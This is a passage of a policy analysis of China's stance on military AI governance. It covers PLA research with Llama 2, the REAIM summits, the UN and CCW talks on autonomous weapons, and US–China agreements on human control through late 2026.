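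Cheung also cites work closer to combat. Engineers at the state aircraft maker AVIC ran a simulation in which Llama 2 chose settings for jamming enemy radar while other AI programs adjusted the tactics in real time. Scores for the jamming strategy rose by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at the arms manufacturer Norinco studied using Llama 2 to direct simulated forces in training exercises.

These published papers and simulations show what Chinese military researchers want to do with language models, but not that any unit uses ChatBIT. They also don't contradict the limits China has proposed. Chinese diplomats have asked armies to control AI, but have never asked them to give it up. A PLA weapon that nobody could suspend would be a better example of hypocrisy, because a chatbot that summarises public documents is not a weapon and a radar jammer would not meet the first of the five criteria.

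Cheung's evidence is more relevant to compliance. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the researchers went ahead anyway. Breaking a foreign company's terms is much less serious than breaking a treaty, but the episode gives other governments a reason to want verification, which China's proposals lack.

Governments also commonly develop a weapon while negotiating limits on it. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear missiles throughout their arms control talks in the 1970s. A state that stopped first would have less to bargain with and would be at a disadvantage if the talks failed. Qi Haotian of Peking University, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, observes that new technologies are often militarised before there are rules for them. China would probably do this research whether or not it was sincere about limits, so the research is weak evidence either way.

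The PLA would give up almost nothing under China's 2022 definition, which suggests that China would not accept a limit that required a significant concession. The United States has at least published a directive for its own forces, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a senior review of certain autonomous weapons. Qi's essay describes China's approach as more explicitly regulatory, but its examples are diplomatic papers rather than rules for the PLA.

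China has been more open than some other powers to a treaty. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supported negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature", once states agreed on what kinds of weapon it should cover. It did not say who would decide when the conditions were mature. A month later, China's *Working paper* (2025) again called the CCW the most appropriate forum.

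In November 2026 the CCW's review conference agreed only to continue work on a possible accord until 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Russia led the objections to a stronger mandate, while China was among the states that said they supported or were open to a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting, *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). China's position counts in its favour, but it risked little by supporting a protocol while Russia was blocking one, and the summary does not specify which weapons China wanted the protocol to cover.

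### Doubts among Chinese experts

China also has selfish reasons to want some limits. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examines 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Affiliates of the PLA and its academies wrote 20 of them, and people in the defence industry wrote 16.

Many of these experts did not trust the technology. They wrote that AI could not reliably tell combatants from civilians, that nobody could explain its recommendations, and that an enemy could deceive it with specially designed inputs. Some feared accidental escalation or attacks on friendly forces. Others pointed out that China had not fought a war in over four decades and so had little combat data to train its systems on. Exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of real fighting.

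These articles, written in Chinese for other specialists, show that concern about unreliable AI extends beyond what Chinese diplomats tell foreigners. Their writers still favoured developing the technology and mostly wanted to fix it with better data, algorithms and testing, though at least one explicitly urged caution in using it. Bresnick does not claim that they influenced PLA policy, and warns that censorship may have affected what they published. The articles also predate the large advances in AI since 2022, so some of their technical complaints may be out of date.

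### Criticism of the United States and the PLA's own use of AI

Chinese officials have held American practice to a stricter standard than the one in their own proposals. On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin about the US military's extensive use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran, and about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI.

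*Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, published by China's Ministry of National Defense, gives spokesman Jiang's reply in Chinese and English. Jiang warned against letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" and giving algorithms power over life and death, and said that the disaster in the film *The Terminator* could become real. Only the English version includes a clause requiring all relevant weapons to be under human control.

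The 2022 definition would not ban a program that recommends targets to an officer, however strongly it influenced the officer's decision. Jiang's objection to excessive influence could cover such a program. If China turned that objection into a rule, the rule would also restrict the PLA, whose researchers want AI to help commanders plan missions and make decisions quickly. China's stated position and its military aims come closer to conflicting here than in the case of ChatBIT.

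The government openly says it is building up military AI. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stated that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", and in the same sentence that it "advances its military intelligence", meaning the use of AI and related technology throughout its forces. But Qi writes that neither China nor the United States is willing to appear weak in military AI, and that each tends to treat the other's new deployments as a reason to spend more.

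Qi also reported in June 2026 that both countries had integrated AI widely into their weapons, support platforms and other systems at the tactical level, although the scope of these uses was still fairly limited. In the essay, Qi mentions faster intelligence processing, more autonomous unmanned systems and quicker links between detecting a target and firing at it, but does not name the Chinese weapons involved or say which can attack without a person's approval.

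## How did the forum relate to the Seoul summit and the UN talks?

The 11th Xiangshan Forum had no formal connection with the Seoul summit or with the UN talks on military AI. It opened two days after the summit ended, and He Lei's call that week for UN restrictions matched the Chinese government's preference for the UN. No known source shows a more direct link between the discussions in Beijing and those in Seoul. China declined to endorse the summit's closing document but later joined a UN process that grew out of it.

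### Who meets where

The Seoul meeting was the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands began in The Hague in 2023. REAIM, the CCW, the General Assembly and the Xiangshan Forum work in very different ways:

| Setting | Who convenes it | Who takes part | What results | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM | A host government with partner states | Invited governments, companies, scholars and campaigners | A declaration that states may endorse | No |
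| CCW | The states that have joined the convention | Mainly those states, which decide by consensus | Reports, and possibly a new protocol | A protocol would bind the states that accept it |
| UN General Assembly | The UN | All member states, which decide by vote | Resolutions and reports | No |
| Xiangshan Forum | Two Chinese institutions with ties to the state | Invited officials, officers and scholars | Speeches and discussion, with no known agreed text on military AI | No |

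The Geneva talks under the CCW deal only with autonomous weapons, so they cover the loitering munition from the earlier example but not the program that ranks buildings for an officer to approve. The REAIM summits cover both but consider only voluntary measures (Klare and Liang, 2024, *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*).

Russia sent a deputy defence minister to Beijing but had no delegation in Seoul. The Seoul organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024), which draws on Reuters; Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), an AFP report; and Palayer and Bruun's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook. The Japan Times was therefore probably mistaken in counting Russia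 among the participants that refused to sign the closing document.

### The Blueprint for Action

South Korea hosted the summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Most of it was a conference, with three main panel discussions, 47 smaller sessions and an exhibition by Korean companies, according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). On the second day, government representatives met at a ministerial roundtable, and the closing session then adopted the Blueprint for Action.

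The ministry counted 61 states that endorsed the Blueprint. The Japan Times gave 60, out of 96 participating countries, and Palayer and Bruun later gave 63. The Blueprint invites further states to join, so the higher figure may include late endorsements. News reports said about 30 countries did not endorse it, although 61 out of 96 leaves 35. The ministry said "over 90" states were represented at the roundtable, so some of the 96 countries may have had participants at the summit but no government representative at the roundtable.

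The Blueprint has 20 points, all reproduced in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024). The Blueprint states that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that states need to maintain "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate", so an officer who approves a target every half-minute might count as appropriately involved. A separate provision asks that personnel be able to understand, explain and trace an AI system's outputs, which would help that officer more.

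The passage on nuclear weapons is more precise, calling for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on their use. The United States, France and the United Kingdom had used nearly the same words in a joint paper in August 2022, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Because "informing" includes the work of early-warning centres, a state that followed the passage would keep people involved in judging whether an attack was real, as well as in ordering the response. It could still use an AI model to merge satellite and radar signals.

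The Blueprint names design flaws, biased data, misuse, miscalculation and escalation as risks of military AI, and says that states need to identify, assess and address them. But it does not require a risk assessment before a system enters service. States only "commit to engaging in further discussions" about measures such as testing protocols, national oversight and continuous monitoring, so a government could endorse the Blueprint and still give its officers an untested targeting program. The Blueprint also encourages states to develop legal reviews and share what they have learned.

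The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that the process was moving from shared understanding towards action, but DW reported that he later wrote on X that there were "no principles and agreements yet". Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute thought a slow pace was sensible, because many countries might refuse to take part if others rushed ahead with rules.

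### China's position in Seoul

China had endorsed the first summit's Call to Action in 2023, according to DW. (*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a 2026 Reuters story in Dawn, reports that China endorsed neither earlier document. This is probably an error, since DW named China as an endorser and was itself using Reuters material.) The Call was also non-binding. Its text, published by REAIM (2023), stressed the "paramount importance" of responsible use and full respect for international law.

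Ma Shengkun, a deputy director general in the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation to Seoul. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), citing Xinhua, reports that Ma said all countries, and especially the major powers, should be prudent and responsible, respect one another's security concerns, and avoid miscalculation and an arms race. Ma also encouraged states to assess risks, train personnel and apply different controls to different kinds of system. Little of this conflicts with the Blueprint, and Ma's advice on risk assessment was in some ways more practical.

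On 11 September, the day before the Beijing forum opened, a reporter from Dragon TV, a Chinese broadcaster, asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about the Seoul summit, but only for details of China's attendance (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). Mao listed China's five principles, said that other parties had recognised them well, and promised that China would remain "open and constructive". She did not mention the Blueprint or explain why China had declined to endorse it. Global Times accused Reuters and other foreign media of hyping the refusal, but did not explain it either.

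Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) reports that some observers suspect China did not endorse the summit's Blueprint because it wants to be free to build AI into its forces as fast as it can, particularly as American restrictions limit its access to advanced chips. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the Blueprint, which is not binding and says that work on responsible AI need not hamper research. The United States, which is competing with China in military AI, endorsed it.

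The foundation also argues that China prefers UN-led frameworks to agreements it sees as dominated by the West. At the roundtable, China pointed to its own Global AI Governance Initiative, and in July 2024 the General Assembly had adopted China's resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. This explanation fits China's record better, but it is incomplete because China endorsed the document from the 2023 summit, which was also held outside the UN.

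The text had changed since then. DW notes that the passage on weapons of mass destruction was new. The Blueprint also calls for "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI from irresponsible actors, which China might read as support for export controls. It also acknowledges a declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. Any of these could have deterred China, but no Chinese official is known to have said so.

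Like China, India and Israel attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse its framework. Pakistan, a close partner of China, was among the endorsers listed in Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024).

Chinese scholars took an active part in the summit. *CISS Experts Attend the Second REAIM Summit* (2024), published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes a session that the centre organised on the risks of military AI, with speakers from Peking University, the UN's disarmament research institute and the American AI company Anthropic. The speakers favoured international cooperation on governance and a role for companies and researchers as well as states. The centre's account, published on 11 September, does not mention the Xiangshan Forum, and neither do Mao's answer and the Global Times report.

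### From Seoul to the General Assembly

That autumn, South Korea and the Netherlands submitted a draft resolution on military AI to the UN with 21 co-sponsors, and it became resolution 79/239. Palayer and Bruun write that it kept the spirit of the Blueprint but dropped the reference to weapons of mass destruction. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons.

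The vote was 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Palayer and Bruun write that the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, held this vote on 24 December 2024. The committee had already approved the draft on 6 November, so the figures probably come from the final vote of the full Assembly.

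China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or was among the 27 of the UN's 193 members that did not vote. A vote in favour seems more likely because China submitted its views the following spring. Russia objected that the resolution would fragment existing talks and reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states. China could have made the same complaint about a text that began in Seoul, but did not. This supports the idea that China prefers the UN, although the resolution may also have been easier to accept because it left out the passage on weapons of mass destruction.

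The UN Secretary-General's report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace*, followed in June 2025. It contains replies from 31 member states and the European Union. China's and Russia's are included, but there is none from the United States. States worried about shorter decision times, excessive trust in machines, unintended escalation and a widening technological gap. Several stressed human control over nuclear weapons. States also saw benefits, such as better information about where civilians are, and some asked others not to stigmatise the technology.

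The summary rarely names the countries that hold a view, and phrases such as "several States" make it hard to tell how many governments share a concern. The report is more useful as a list of what states might negotiate about than as a measure of agreement.

In June 2026 states held informal exchanges on military AI at the UN. On 15 June Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, called military AI an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Shen said that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times and asked for a consensus-based framework with universal participation. Consensus, which the talks in Geneva already require, lets any state block a rule it dislikes.

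### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW's expert group met from 26 to 30 August 2024, less than two weeks before the Seoul summit. It was working on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revises as talks proceed. Palayer and Bruun describe growing support for a two-tier treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. China similarly divides these weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, but its ban would be much narrower than many states wanted.

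Most delegations, with Russia the main exception, agreed that weapons should be prohibited if nobody can reasonably anticipate or control their behaviour and effects. They disagreed about weapons whose actions nobody can explain or trace to a responsible person. The Red Cross, Austria, Mexico and Pakistan thought the law of war ruled these out too, while the United States did not. Pakistan and New Zealand also wanted to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and allow them to attack only objects. Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom rejected such fixed limits because they thought the lawfulness of an attack depends on context.

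The atmosphere in 2024 was constructive, but Palayer and Bruun say this was largely because the group did not have to adopt a report that year. The difficult decision came at the review conference in November 2026. Before the conference, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed negotiations on a draft protocol, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, also reports that 163 countries supported a General Assembly resolution on such weapons on 29 October.

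That majority did not help in Geneva. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's report from the conference, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). States settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA also attributed the weaker outcome to American opposition, and noted that the mandate left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. The convention's 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026.

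China had been at least open to a protocol, but the consensus rule, which Shen had endorsed for military AI in general, allowed Russia to stop it. States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate it in the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, or among themselves, but Russia and the United States would probably stay out.

### The third REAIM summit

The REAIM summits also lost support. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Dawn reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its document, Pathways to Action, at the summit. The number had reached 40 by late February, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. A later list, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes 45 countries, still well below the 61 at Seoul.

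Neither China nor the United States endorsed the joint declaration on military AI. China had also declined to endorse the 2024 document, but the United States had supported both earlier documents. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reports that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries reluctant to sign. The declaration's 20 principles were moderate and included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. States were to share information on their national oversight only where this was "consistent with national security".

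RSIS doubted whether there would be a fourth summit and argued that any future meeting should focus on something other than outcome documents. The American refusal makes China's decision in Seoul look less unusual. By 2026 the two countries with the most advanced AI were both outside the process, so any agreement between them had to be reached elsewhere.

### Agreements between China and the United States

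Two months after the Seoul summit, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025) presents their statement alongside the Blueprint. China evidently accepted the basic principle, despite the Fortune headline about its refusal to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons. However, the presidents' commitment was narrower than the Blueprint's because it covered the decision but not the actions that inform it.

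In mid-2026, Robin Geiss of the UN's disarmament research institute told an audience at Tsinghua University that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. Geiss suggested that China and the United States discuss a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define. At the same event, retired PLA colonel Zhou Bo said that the two countries should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe, according to Yang's *'Machine warfare is coming'*.

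After a three-day summit in Washington that September, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Their governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The incident channel could be valuable if, for example, a software error caused one side's drone to attack the other's ship, but the published descriptions do not specify whether it covers military incidents.

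Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report. Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", then described it as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

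A rule for every military decision might require a person to approve each vehicle that the loitering munition attacks. A rule for major operations would not require this approval, because a commander would already have ordered the operation. Neither rule would slow down the officer with the list of buildings, who is already involved. The two governments have not explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

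Bessent did not mention the dialogue planned for November in his reported remarks, and it is unclear whether the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
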